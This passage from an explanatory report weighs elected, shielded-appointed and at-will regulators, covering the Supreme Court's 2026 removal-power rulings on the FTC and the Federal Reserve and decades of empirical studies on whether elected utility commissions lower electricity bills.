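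Guerriero expects elected regulators to try harder than appointed ones, which seems to contradict Alesina and Tabellini but follows from the same reasoning. Regulators tend to have similar backgrounds, so their abilities probably do not vary much, and a little extra effort can win many votes. That effort leads to lower prices under election.

The same effort discourages investment. In an example that ignores the judge, low costs would save a utility $20 million a year. An elected regulator detects low costs 60 percent of the time and an appointed one 40 percent, so a low-cost utility can expect to keep $8 million under election or $12 million under appointment. An investment costing $2.5 million a year would raise the chance of low costs by 25 percentage points. It would save $5 million a year on average, so it is worth making. But the utility would keep only $2 million of that under election,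 compared with $3 million under appointment, so it would invest only if the regulator were appointed. Guerriero's general result requires that customers do not cut their use much when the price rises, which is realistic for electricity.

Appointment protects investment here because appointees find out less, which is an awkward defence of expert regulators. It also conflicts with Maskin and Tirole, who expect shielded officials to find out more. They assume that voters see only the decision and so punish an official for acting on unpopular information, whereas Guerriero assumes that voters see how thoroughly the official investigated and reward it. Guerriero argues that the press follows rate cases closely enough to make this possible. Where it does not, Maskin and Tirole's assumption is more plausible, and elected commissioners have less reason to investigate.

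Guerriero also tested the model on prices and costs in American states, and reported results consistent with it.

### Experts who serve somebody else

An expert whom nobody can punish may spend an entire career serving the industry or following the habits of a profession. Maskin and Tirole include this danger in their model. In the example, one in five of the shielded commissioners works against the public and stays in office anyway. If appointees were right less often than voters, a referendum would be the better choice under Maskin and Tirole's formula.

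One option is to narrow what shielded officials may decide, as the law does for courts, which can rule only on the cases that people bring. Shorter terms would also limit the damage from wrong decisions. For example, suppose a commissioner who makes two decisions has an 80 percent chance of getting both right and a 20 percent chance of getting both wrong. With a different commissioner for each decision, the chance that both are wrong falls to 4 percent, although the average number of right decisions stays at 1.6. However, new commissioners have to learn the job.

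Alesina and Tabellini reply that an industry can influence politicians more easily than appointees. It can legally fund politicians' campaigns, but appointees have no campaigns to fund, and bribing them is a crime. Guerriero adds that an appointee who neglects the public's business for a bribe also loses reputation. The utility would have to compensate the appointee for that loss, which may make the bribe too expensive if the appointee values reputation enough or the likely punishment is severe.

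These replies are convincing about bribes but much less so about jobs. Hiring a former regulator is often legal, and in Guerriero's own model, regulators who hope to work for the industry put less effort into uncovering its costs. This is a bigger problem for Alesina and Tabellini, because appointees in their model work hard in the hope of getting a better job. If most employers who want an expert on electricity prices are utilities, an appointee may advance faster by pleasing the utilities than by regulating them well.

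The respect of fellow professionals is a safer motive, but its effect depends on what the profession admires. Engineers may value a grid that never fails more than customers would if they knew what it cost. Alesina and Tabellini's best example of a successful appointee is a central banker with a clear instruction to keep inflation low, but a commission that has to weigh bills against blackouts has no single target.

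Appointing officials without shielding them offers few of these benefits. Most appointed officials answer to a superior, as Maskin and Tirole acknowledge, and US presidents can now dismiss most heads of federal agencies at will. Such officials may not have to please voters, but they have a strong reason to tell a governor or president what they want to hear.

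## The case for regulators who answer to a president or governor

A regulator whom the president or governor can fire at any time has good reason to follow that person's wishes, and supporters of the third position think this is right. They argue that regulators exercise power that voters gave to the chief executive, who should therefore choose them, direct them and take the blame for what they do. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* made this the rule for most federal agencies. On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled six to three that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, for any reason or none.

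### Whom voters can blame

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on a chain that James Madison described in 1789, in which junior officials depend on their superiors, the superiors on the president, and the president on the voters. If Congress forbids the president to fire an official, it breaks the chain between that official and the voters.

Suppose the FTC lets two hospital companies merge and their prices rise. The commissioners are not elected, and if the law protects their jobs, the president can blame the predecessor who appointed them, and members of Congress can blame the commission. A president who could have replaced the commissioners does not have that excuse. Roberts took this point from Alexander Hamilton, who argued in 1788 that when several people share executive power, each can accuse the others and the public cannot tell who is at fault. Most of the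 first state governors could act only with the consent of a council, and the drafters of the Constitution wanted to avoid that arrangement.

The power to appoint is not enough for this purpose, because a new president inherits officials someone else chose. Ulysses Grant complained to Congress in 1869, asking how such officials would serve an administration they knew did not trust them.

Roberts also denied that protected commissioners are free of politics. Congress votes on their budgets and can summon them to hearings, so officials with less to fear from the president have more reason to please Congress. He quoted *Presidential Administration*, a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor. Kagan argued that presidential direction makes agencies more responsive to the public and makes it easier to see who is responsible for a decision. But she accepted that Congress may protect officials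 from the president, and as a justice she dissented in *Slaughter*.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, added that fixed terms do not always protect experts. One of his examples was William Humphrey, a former congressman who joined the FTC in 1925. Humphrey's main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and close ties to lumber companies in the Northwest, which the FTC had recently investigated. A rule that stops a president from firing honest regulators also protects those who serve the industries they oversee.

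All of this assumes that voters will punish a president for bad regulation. That threat is weakened because voters judge a president on many issues at once, and few choose one because of merger policy. It is weaker still in a second term, when the president cannot run again.

The argument is strongest where protected officials can obstruct a president for years, but the FTC was not such a case. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Trump named a new chair on the first day, and the old one resigned a few weeks later, leaving two members from each party. In March, while Trump's nominee for the empty seat was waiting for a Senate vote, the president fired both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Confirming the nominee would have given Republicans a majority anyway, so the firings made little difference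 to who would control the commission. They did remove the members most likely to object to its decisions.

Regulators with longer terms are less accountable to a president or governor. The FTC's five members serve staggered seven-year terms, so a seat opens about every 17 months and a president can expect to fill about three of the five in four years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms. If nobody leaves early, a president who serves four years fills only two of those seats.

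### The dissent

In a dissent that Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that officials should answer to the public but treated this as one aim among several. Others are stability and fair treatment, which can matter more when an agency decides whether a particular company has broken the law. Sotomayor cited Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice, who feared that an unlimited power to fire would make officials the president's tools and discourage honourable people from serving.

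Sotomayor also argued that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, could use the budget process to affect its policies, and could fire a commissioner for neglect or misconduct. The commission's priorities shifted under Presidents Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, although the law protected its members from being fired without cause throughout.

The dissenters thought that elected politicians, not judges, should weigh these aims for each agency. Congress had been creating protected commissions for more than a century, and over a dozen presidents had accepted them. Legislators gave these commissions wide powers, believing that no president would fully control them.

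Gorsuch shared that last concern despite voting with the majority. Many commissions write rules, enforce the law and judge disputes, and the president now controls all of that work. Gorsuch imagined a business that has fallen out of favour with the White House. It might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, then face a new FTC rule against one of its practices, a workplace safety case, and finally a prosecution for an offence that the securities regulator has just defined. If Congress tries to take these powers back, the president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

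Both sides appealed to the founders as well. In 1789, the First Congress deleted a clause that would have made the secretary of foreign affairs "removable by the President". Supporters of the deletion said the clause implied that Congress was granting the power. Roberts concluded that the power belongs to the president and that Congress cannot limit it. Sotomayor replied that the House had debated only whether the president had the power at all, not whether Congress could restrict it.

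Others have found the same debates less conclusive than Roberts did. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's Removal Power* identifies several competing positions and warns that the debates may not settle the question. In the Brennan Center for Justice's *It Ends in a Monarchy* (2026), the law professors Jonathan Gienapp and Andrea Katz describe disagreement from the nation's earliest days. The practical argument about blame does not depend on who is right about 1789, and it applies equally to governors and presidents.

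### Why Congress cannot create an elected regulator

States can elect or appoint their regulators, but Congress can choose only among kinds of appointment. Under the Appointments Clause in Article II of the Constitution, the president nominates principal officers, including the heads of agencies, and appoints them if the Senate agrees. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint the inferior officers who work under them.

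The Court enforced these limits in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created a Federal Election Commission with six voting members and let its own leaders pick four of them. The justices held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer and must be appointed as the Appointments Clause requires. Congressional leaders therefore could not choose commissioners who made binding rules and brought lawsuits.

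By the same reasoning, electing the members of the FTC, or of a new regulator with similar powers, would take a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Congress could perhaps arrange an advisory vote, but the president could still nominate the loser.

In *Buckley*, the justices treated investigating and informing differently, because that work may simply help Congress legislate. Congress would have more freedom in choosing the members of a body that only studied an industry and published reports, but such a body could not order a company to do anything.

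### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

The Constitution contains no similar rule about firing officers, apart from impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that President Woodrow Wilson could fire a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote more broadly that presidents must be able to remove the people who carry out the laws for them.

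Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner with ties to the lumber industry, over policy disagreements, although the law allowed removal only for cause. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for the executor. They reasoned that the FTC worked partly like a legislature and partly like a court, so its members were not exercising the president's power.

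Congress went on to create dozens of protected commissions, but the Court's justification for them weakened over time. In 1988, the justices acknowledged that the powers the FTC held in 1935 would now count as at least partly executive. In 2020, they refused to extend the exception to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director instead of a commission.

In *Slaughter*, Roberts reasoned that the FTC does executive work when it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues companies in federal court. He concluded that the president must therefore be able to fire the people in charge of it. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, but did not decide what happens to bodies that exercise no executive power, or to specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

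### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the justices treated the Federal Reserve differently. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. No president had done this before in the bank's 111-year history. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices let Cook stay in office while the case continues and upheld the law that allows a president to fire governors only "for cause".

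Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, relied on two early national banks that were largely free of presidential control. Congress chartered the second in 1816, and private stockholders chose 20 of its 25 directors. Hamilton had warned that the mere suspicion of political meddling would destroy a public bank's credit. His warning resembles the argument for shielding utility regulators so that investors will believe the regulators' promises.

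Sotomayor asked why that reasoning should protect only bodies that influence monetary policy. Roberts relied mainly on history, answering that early Congresses had set up independent banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is the only exception so far, and the two rulings suggest that the Court may look for a founding-era precedent before it allows another. Regulators of modern industries will struggle to find one. Congress probably cannot get around this by giving those regulators' work to the Federal Reserve, because the majority in *Cook* declined to approve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

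Even the governors' protection has limits. To remove one, a president needs a serious reason and must explain the evidence and allow a reply, which can be in writing. Courts can then review the decision. The justices did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true or serious enough, and they left Trump free to try again.

In October 2026, Trump set up a committee to investigate Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook, with a White House hearing planned for November 5, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The hearing was moved to December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Cook has refused to attend, and her lawyers called the outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate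 in White House hearing* (2026).

### What Congress and the states can still decide

Congress can still write fixed terms into law, but they no longer guarantee that an official will serve until the term ends. In *Cook*, Roberts explained that without protection from removal, a term only limits how long an official can serve without being reappointed.

Rules on party balance have also become much weaker. No more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to one party, but a president can fire all the Democrats and leave their seats empty. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) expects opponents to challenge party-balance rules and fixed terms in court.

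The Senate's power to confirm appointees is unchanged, and Roberts expressly affirmed it. It gives the Senate some say over who replaces a fired official but none over the firing itself, so it is a weak check on a president who is content to leave the post vacant.

Congress also still controls funding, and it can fund an agency without a yearly vote. That does less to protect the agency from the president, who can fire its head over how the agency spends the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its funds from the Federal Reserve on request, and in February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, requested nothing for the next quarter.

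Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that the ruling did not directly address inferior officers and civil servants but opened the way to arguments that the president may fire them too. If their protection survives, Congress could still shield the engineers and economists who prepare decisions, though not the commissioners.

None of this binds the states, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, while a governor's powers come from the state's own constitution and laws. States can keep electing regulators, protecting appointed ones from removal, or letting governors fire them at will, as many already do with insurance commissioners.

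### Whether legal protection makes officials independent

Roberts and Sotomayor both assume that legal protection changes how officials behave. Economists have tested this assumption most thoroughly on central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with more independent banks did not have visibly lower growth or higher unemployment. But a public that hates inflation may produce both an independent bank and low inflation, and Germans had particular reasons to fear inflation after the 1920s.

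A central bank's legal independence predicts inflation less well where governments ignore the law. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of 72 countries and counted how often the head of each bank changed. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor. Argentina's central bank governors had four-year terms by law, but between 1950 and 1989 they were replaced almost once a year. High turnover is also partly a result of inflation, because governments dismiss central bank governors when prices get out of control.

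Studies of European regulators disagree about how much the law affects their independence. Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compared 16 agencies in western Europe and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) measured independence by how often agency heads left and whether they left soon after a change of government, and found that legal protection helped.

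Protection can also change whom politicians appoint. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2015) examined about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get jobs at agencies with more legal independence. A minister who cannot later fire or instruct a regulator has more reason to choose an ally. This supports Roberts's view that insulation does not remove politics, although an ally with a secure job may outlast the government that appointed them.

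Custom has also mattered in the United States. Members of the Securities and Exchange Commission never had written protection from removal, but Gorsuch observed that they had generally been independent anyway. Two FTC members lost their jobs despite having written protection.

The firings of 2025 quickly changed the membership of several commissions. The FTC fell to two members, both Republicans, and still had only two when the Court ruled in June 2026. Trump also fired Democratic members of the agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). At the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, firing Gwynne Wilcox left two members, one too few to decide cases. Lower courts ordered Wilcox's return, but the justices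 suspended those orders in May 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Grants Emergency Motion on President's Removal Power* (2025) reported. The board could not issue decisions for most of that year.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining commissioners decide cases differently. In September 2025, the FTC won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in a case it had filed in 2023, so losing its Democratic members did not stop it from pursuing a very large company. A proper test would compare how an agency treated the president's friends and critics before and after the firings. Even that would not isolate the effect of the firings, because a new president had taken office only weeks earlier and, in 2025, Trump extended White House review of major rules to many independent agencies.

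## Do elected utility regulators deliver lower bills?

Supporters of electing utility commissioners predict that households will pay less for electricity where voters choose the commission. Economists have tested this since the 1970s by comparing states. Most early studies found no reliable difference, while later ones, which followed states over many years, usually found one.

### The early comparisons

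In 1978, Robert Hagerman and Brian Ratchford studied profits instead of bills, comparing the returns that elected and appointed commissions allowed shareholders to earn. Elected commissions did not allow lower returns than appointed ones. Commissioners with longer terms allowed higher returns, which suggests that insulation from voters mattered more than the method of selection. In 1983, Malcolm Harris and Peter Navarro compared average electricity prices for a single year, 1980. Electricity was cheaper in states that elected their regulators, but Harris and Navarro could not attribute the difference to elections.

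Primeaux and Mann (1984) reported both results in *A Seemingly Unrelated Regression Analysis of Regulator Selection and Electricity Prices* and added a larger test. They collected the bills that about 70 private utilities charged for seven levels of use in 1967, 1973 and 1979, and adjusted for taxes, wages, production costs and other differences between companies. They expected elections to matter more after 1969, when inflation began pushing utilities to request frequent price increases.

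The table shows their results for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. The last column, calculated from their standard errors, gives the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Year | Average monthly bill | Extra charge under appointed regulators | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | $18.77 | −$1.43 | −$2.70 to −$0.16 |
| 1973 | $22.14 | $0.34 | −$1.29 to $1.97 |
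| 1979 | $43.45 | $1.46 | −$2.51 to $5.44 |

In 1967, bills were lower under appointed regulators. By 1973 the difference had reversed for some customers, including small households and large factories, but in 1979 none of the seven differences was statistically significant. Primeaux and Mann found little evidence that elected regulators set substantially lower prices. They suggested that fuel costs, state law and the courts might leave regulators too little freedom to behave differently.

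Kenneth Costello reviewed the early work in the same year and reached a similar conclusion. Besley quotes him as concluding that the way regulators are selected "probably makes little difference to the average ratepayer".

These studies were too small to support a confident "no". Only 14 of Primeaux and Mann's utilities operated under elected commissions. They came from seven states, six of them in or near the Deep South, and four were in Florida. The range for 1979 includes both no difference and a saving of more than $5 on a $43 monthly bill under elected commissions.

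In *The selection of public utility commissioners*, Boyes and McDowell (1989) argued that researchers should have been comparing commissions by how close commissioners are to the consumers they serve, rather than by whether those consumers elect them. Using a large sample of utilities from 1981 to 1983, they found that commissions set lower prices when they answered to a more narrowly defined group of consumers. This could help explain the mixed results, because elected commissions are not all equally close to voters. In 2021, for example, voters elected members statewide for seven commissions and by district for six, according to S&P Global.

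### Besley and Coate's test

Besley and Coate's model predicts that governors will appoint regulators friendly to industry, and they tested it on a much longer record. They followed 44 states that kept the same method of choosing regulators from 1960 to 1997. Households in states that elected their regulators paid about $60 a year less for electricity in 1992 dollars, or roughly 8 percent of a typical household's bill at the time. The results for commercial and industrial customers were weaker.

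Their method has two steps. The first estimates an equation of the form

p<sub>st</sub> = α<sub>s</sub> + β<sub>t</sub> + φx<sub>st</sub> + ε<sub>st</sub>

where p<sub>st</sub> is the price in state s in year t, β<sub>t</sub> captures whatever affected the whole country that year, and x<sub>st</sub> stands for the state's production costs, population, income and similar measures. ε<sub>st</sub> is the unexplained remainder. The term α<sub>s</sub>, called a state fixed effect, is the amount by which the state's price stays above or below what the rest of the equation predicts.

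The second step compares these fixed effects between electing and appointing states. Suppose they average 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in appointing states and 7.4 cents in electing states. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would then pay $60 less under an elected commission.

Besley and Coate needed the second step because none of the 44 states changed how it chose regulators. Within each state, they therefore could not separate the effect of elections from that of mountains, old power plants or anything else that stayed the same.

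Averaging over 38 years improves on the early studies because one unusual year can no longer decide the result. But the test is still not a before-and-after comparison. The 1,672 yearly prices are reduced to 44 fixed effects, at most eleven of them from electing states. If those states have some other lasting advantage that isn't in the equation, its effect will appear in the second step as an effect of elections.

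Besley and Coate's second test is less exposed to this problem. They measured how much of a change in production costs reached customers, and found that less of it did in states that elect their regulators. They compared each state's prices with its own prices in other years, so a permanent advantage such as a nearby dam cannot by itself produce the result. The result could still be misleading if the same rise in measured fuel costs affected utilities in the two groups of states differently.

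Suppose the invented utility from earlier, which sells 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year at 15 cents each, has to pay an extra cent per kilowatt-hour for fuel. An appointed commission lets it charge 16 cents, while an elected one allows 15.75. Under the elected commission, customers pay $6.25 million a year less, and the shareholders' return falls from 10 to 8.75 percent. But if fuel then becomes a cent cheaper and the elected commission again passes on only three-quarters of the change, customers miss out on a quarter of the saving. Slow adjustment therefore helps consumers mainly when costs are rising, as they did through most of the 1970s.

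### Florida, Texas and the other states that switched

States that switched between electing and appointing regulators can be compared before and after the change, a comparison missing from Besley and Coate's main test. According to Besley, fourteen states elected their utility commissioners in 1960 and eleven did in 1997, and six changed their method between those years. Florida and Texas are the largest of those that moved from election to appointment.

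Florida's switch from elected to appointed commissioners in January 1979 doesn't clearly show which kind delivers lower bills. The average bill in Primeaux and Mann's sample almost doubled over six years of that decade, so a comparison of Florida's bills before and after the switch has to separate the effect of the new commissioners from the effect of oil prices. The new commissioners also inherited prices that their elected predecessors had set, which is why Primeaux and Mann still counted Florida as an electing state for 1979.

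Texas is a worse test of whether elected regulators lower bills, because the state did not regulate electric utilities until 1976. Its elected Railroad Commission regulated other industries, so there are no electricity prices from an elected state commission to compare with those under the appointed one. Any change in Texas bills might reflect the start of state regulation rather than how the regulators were chosen.

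The same difficulty arises in Minnesota, which switched to appointing its regulators between 1967 and 1976 and began regulating electricity in 1975. South Carolina and Tennessee changed their rules in 1996, a year before Besley and Coate's data end. The six switches therefore provide much less evidence than they appear to.

### Treating selection as a choice

If cheap electricity makes a state more likely to elect its commissioners, low prices could be a cause of elections instead of a result.

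Guerriero found signs of this in data on 49 states from 1970 to 1997. States that got a larger share of their power from hydropower, which is usually cheap, were more likely to elect their regulators. A state with a share 20 percentage points higher was 1.8 points more likely to elect them. States where Republicans controlled both houses of the legislature were 3.3 points less likely to do so. States also tended to use the same method as their neighbours.

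To deal with this, Guerriero used instrumental variables. This method requires factors that affect how a state chooses its regulators but have no other effect on electricity prices, and it uses only the variation in selection that those factors predict. Guerriero used Republican control of the legislature and the shares of neighbouring states that elected their regulators and high court judges.

On these estimates, switching from appointed to elected regulators lowers prices by about 30 percent, and electing high court judges lowers them by nearly 10 percent. Judges matter because parties often appeal commissions' decisions. Guerriero cites figures showing that parties appealed 37 percent of decisions between 1974 and 1979, and that courts partly reversed 44 percent of those.

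A 30 percent effect is too large to take literally. The hypothetical utility collects $375 million a year, so a 30 percent cut would reduce its revenue by $112.5 million, but its shareholders earn only $50 million. Even eliminating all profit would achieve less than half the cut. The rest would have to come from lower costs, and electing commissioners doesn't reduce a utility's fuel bill or its past borrowing.

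The outside factors are also questionable. Neighbouring states often share fuel supplies, weather and power lines, all of which affect prices directly. A Republican legislature can pass energy laws that change utility bills regardless of who sits on the commission. Guerriero tested whether the factors produced compatible estimates. They passed this standard test, but they could all bias the results in the same direction.

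The results also changed between versions. Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, reported that once the selection method was treated as a choice, only electing judges, not regulators, significantly lowered prices. The 2009 version reported that electing either lowered prices, with a larger effect for regulators. Because the same researcher reached such different answers to the same question, the result probably depends heavily on how the equations are set up.

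In the later version, judges still play an important role in passing on costs. By the simplest method, states that elected judges passed on about half as much of a change in fuel costs to households over the whole period as other states did. States that elected commissioners passed on six-sevenths as much as other states, a difference that was not statistically reliable. From 1970 to 1983, the years around the oil crises, they passed on three-quarters as much, and that difference was reliable. Besley and Coate had found an effect of elected commissioners for every type of customer, but they did not account for how states choose judges.

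Guerriero's more elaborate estimates point the same way but are again hard to believe in full. One implies that where voters elected judges, changes in fuel costs had no effect on household prices over 28 years, which few utilities could have survived. The finding about elected commissioners in the oil-crisis years is more credible, because holding down bills would have won the most votes then.

### Telephones and election years

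Evidence from telephone regulation, which the same commissions handled, somewhat supports the view that elections help consumers. Besley cites a study by Susan Smart that found lower telephone rates in 1985 in states that elected their regulators. The study covers only one year, however, so it has the same weakness as the early work on electricity.

Quast (2006), in *Do Elected Public Utility Commissioners Behave More Politically than Appointed Ones?*, studied the prices telephone companies charged competitors to lease parts of their networks. The commissioners' party had a significant influence on these prices where voters elected them, but little where they were appointed. An average over all elected commissions may therefore hide large differences between Democratic and Republican ones. Party could also explain any gap between states that elect commissioners and states that appoint them.

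Governors' elections seem to affect electricity prices too. In *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?*, Boylan (2018) tracked 339 private and 691 city-owned utilities from 1990 to 2014. Private utilities' prices were about 0.7 percent lower in years when the state elected a governor. City-owned utilities, whose prices state commissions do not control, showed no similar drop, so the pattern is less likely to be a coincidence.

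The dip was larger under appointed commissions than elected ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Boylan's older data, from 1964 to 1979, the dip appeared only in states with appointed commissions. This fits poorly with the theory that governors can ignore electricity because voters judge them on other things. Apparently, some governors expect voters to notice their electricity bills, and commissioners respond.

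But a 0.7 percent dip saves customers only $7 on a $1,000 annual bill, and only in an election year. A governor can delay a price increase until after the vote without having chosen commissioners who put consumers first. Boylan found that the dip was largest in the states that reporters had rated most corrupt, reaching about 2.5 percent in Rhode Island, which looks more like manipulation than good service.

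### Recent evidence on profits

A University of Missouri master's thesis, *Do elections prevent regulatory capture?*, examined electricity and gas prices and the outcomes of gas rate cases. It found some evidence that elections help households and industrial customers. Guerriero also cites two 2009 studies of rate reviews, one by Clare Leaver and the other by Adam Fremeth and Guy Holburn, as supporting Besley and Coate. Rate cases reflect commissioners' decisions more directly than bills do, since bills also depend on the weather and the price of gas.

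In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) compared the returns that American commissions have allowed utilities to earn with estimates of the minimum returns shareholders would have needed in order to invest. Over the past three decades, the allowed return was between one and five percentage points too high, depending on the estimate. They estimate that this cost consumers an average of $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion.

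Commissions have not become noticeably stricter since. They allowed electric utilities an average return of 9.84 percent in the first half of 2026, the same as in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

Private utilities serve about three-quarters of American customers, or close to 100 million households. If those households paid the entire $7 billion, it would come to about $70 each, but Besley and Coate found a gap of about $110 in the same prices. The two figures cover periods that only partly overlap, but elected commissions probably could not have produced a gap that large just by trimming generous profits. They would also have had to refuse some of the utilities' costs, discourage spending, or move part of the bill from households to businesses, which would not lower the total.

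Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found reasons for high returns that have no obvious connection to elections. Utilities ask for new rate cases quickly when their cost of capital rises and wait when it falls. Commissions often round the allowed return to a whole number, although a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars. They also tend to allow lower returns when the parties argue a case to the end. This last pattern is only a correlation, but it suggests that a commission with enough staff to contest a utility's claims might save customers money whether its members are elected or appointed.

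### What low prices may cost

If elected regulators do hold down prices, customers may pay for it later, and the first sign would be higher borrowing costs for utilities. Formby, Mishra and Thistle (1995), in *Public Utility Regulation and Bond Ratings*, studied private utilities between 1979 and 1983 and found that electing the commission had a strong negative effect on bond ratings. Lenders usually demand more interest from a company with a lower rating because it is considered less likely to repay.

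Customers normally pay that interest through their bills. The invented utility owes its lenders as much as its shareholders have invested. If an elected commission cuts the shareholders' return by a quarter of a percentage point and lenders then charge a quarter of a point more, the whole saving disappears once the utility has replaced its old loans. Whether customers gain in the long run depends on how much lenders raise their interest rates, which can't be determined from a rating alone.

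Ratings also reflect raters' opinions. Regulation is the most heavily weighted factor in S&P's assessment of a utility's business risk, according to *Assessing U.S. Investor-Owned Utility Regulatory Environments* (Shipman, 2016). S&P Global's utility analysts have written that elected commissions carry more risk for investors, other things being equal, because a candidate who seems open to price increases is unlikely to be popular. If raters already believe this, they may mark down utilities in electing states before any commissioner has treated investors badly. Those utilities would still pay more interest, but that would be weak evidence about how elected regulators behave.

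Davidson and Chandy (1983), in *The Regulatory Environment for Public Utilities*, found that investors' rankings of whole commissions favour those that decide quickly and grant a large part of the rate increases utilities request. A poor ranking may therefore mean that a commission is arbitrary, or only that it is hard on utilities.

Elected commissions no longer do badly in these rankings. Costello returned to the subject in *Should the Governor Appoint PRC Commissioners?* (2020), before New Mexico's vote on ending elections. Three of the eight states that one research firm rated above average in 2016 had elected commissions, as did one of the eight rated below average. Eleven states elected their commissioners, so chance alone would have put about two in each group.

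Appointed commissions can worry investors too. The same firm marked down Maryland's appointed commission partly because of turnover among its members, according to Maryland Matters' *National financial agency downgrades assessment of Md.’s utility regulation*. In December 2021, S&P Global warned that governors, legislatures and courts can also politicise regulation, citing the laws Texas passed after that February's blackouts.

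Costello still recommended that New Mexico appoint its commissioners, mainly because many of the elected ones had been unqualified. The brief describes the evidence on prices as conflicting, a less settled view than the 1984 conclusion that the selection method hardly mattered.

The effect on investment is harder to judge than the effect on ratings. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that raising the allowed return by one percentage point leads a utility to own 3 to 4 percent more capital. By the same estimate, cutting the return by a point would save the invented utility's customers $5 million a year and reduce its $1 billion of plants and wires by $30 million to $40 million. The lower investment is good for customers if the utility would have spent the money on things they did not need, but bad for them if Lim and Yurukoglu are right that utilities invest too little in their local networks.

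Power cuts are a more direct measure. Besley and Coate counted interruptions between 1984 and 1997 and found more of them in states with elected regulators. Besley called this suggestive evidence of lower investment. It supports little more than that, because many electing states are in the South, where hurricanes and thunderstorms bring down power lines, and because a count of interruptions treats a short local failure like a long one that affects a whole city. A fair comparison would use the hours each customer went without power and leave out major storms, or at least adjust for them.

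If states with elected regulators really do have worse power cuts, that could easily outweigh the saving on bills. A household that pays $60 a year less but loses a freezer full of food every other summer may not be better off. Supporters of election who rely on Besley and Coate's price findings also have to take the power cuts seriously, since both results come from comparing the same kinds of states.

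### How strong the evidence is, and a better test

Elected commissions probably kept household bills somewhat lower between the 1960s and the 1990s. The best evidence comes from years when fuel costs rose. Besley and Coate found that elected commissioners passed on less of the increase, and so did Guerriero. The size of the saving is much less certain. Besley and Coate's estimate of 8 percent could include advantages that states with elected commissioners would have had anyway, and Guerriero's attempt to remove those advantages produced a figure that no commission could achieve. The evidence for lower business bills is even weaker.

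The old results may also no longer apply. Many states have let competing companies generate electricity since the late 1990s, so their commissions control a smaller part of the bill. Party control has also changed. Democrats dominated most of the southern states that elected commissioners in the 1970s, whereas Republicans held the majority on every elected commission until November 2026. Lim and Yurukoglu found that more conservative states allow higher returns, which may be why investors no longer rank elected commissions below appointed ones.

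The most convincing study would compare several states that switched between electing and appointing regulators, for reasons unrelated to bills, with similar states that did not switch. It would record what utilities asked for in each rate case, what the commission allowed, and how the commission divided the bill between households and businesses. It would also track borrowing costs, investment and power cuts for perhaps fifteen years, because neglected equipment takes a long time to fail. New Mexico's 2023 switch is a start, but it cannot settle the question because it is only one case and the state changed several rules at once.

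Researchers can compare elected and appointed commissions without waiting for more states to switch, because some utilities serve neighboring states that choose their commissioners differently. Northern States Power, for example, serves parts of Minnesota, where the governor appoints the commission, and of North and South Dakota, where voters elect it. Primeaux and Mann left such companies out of their sample, but these companies are useful because their shareholders and many of their power plants are the same in each state. If elected commissions are tougher, they should allow the same company a lower return than appointed commissions do at about the same time.

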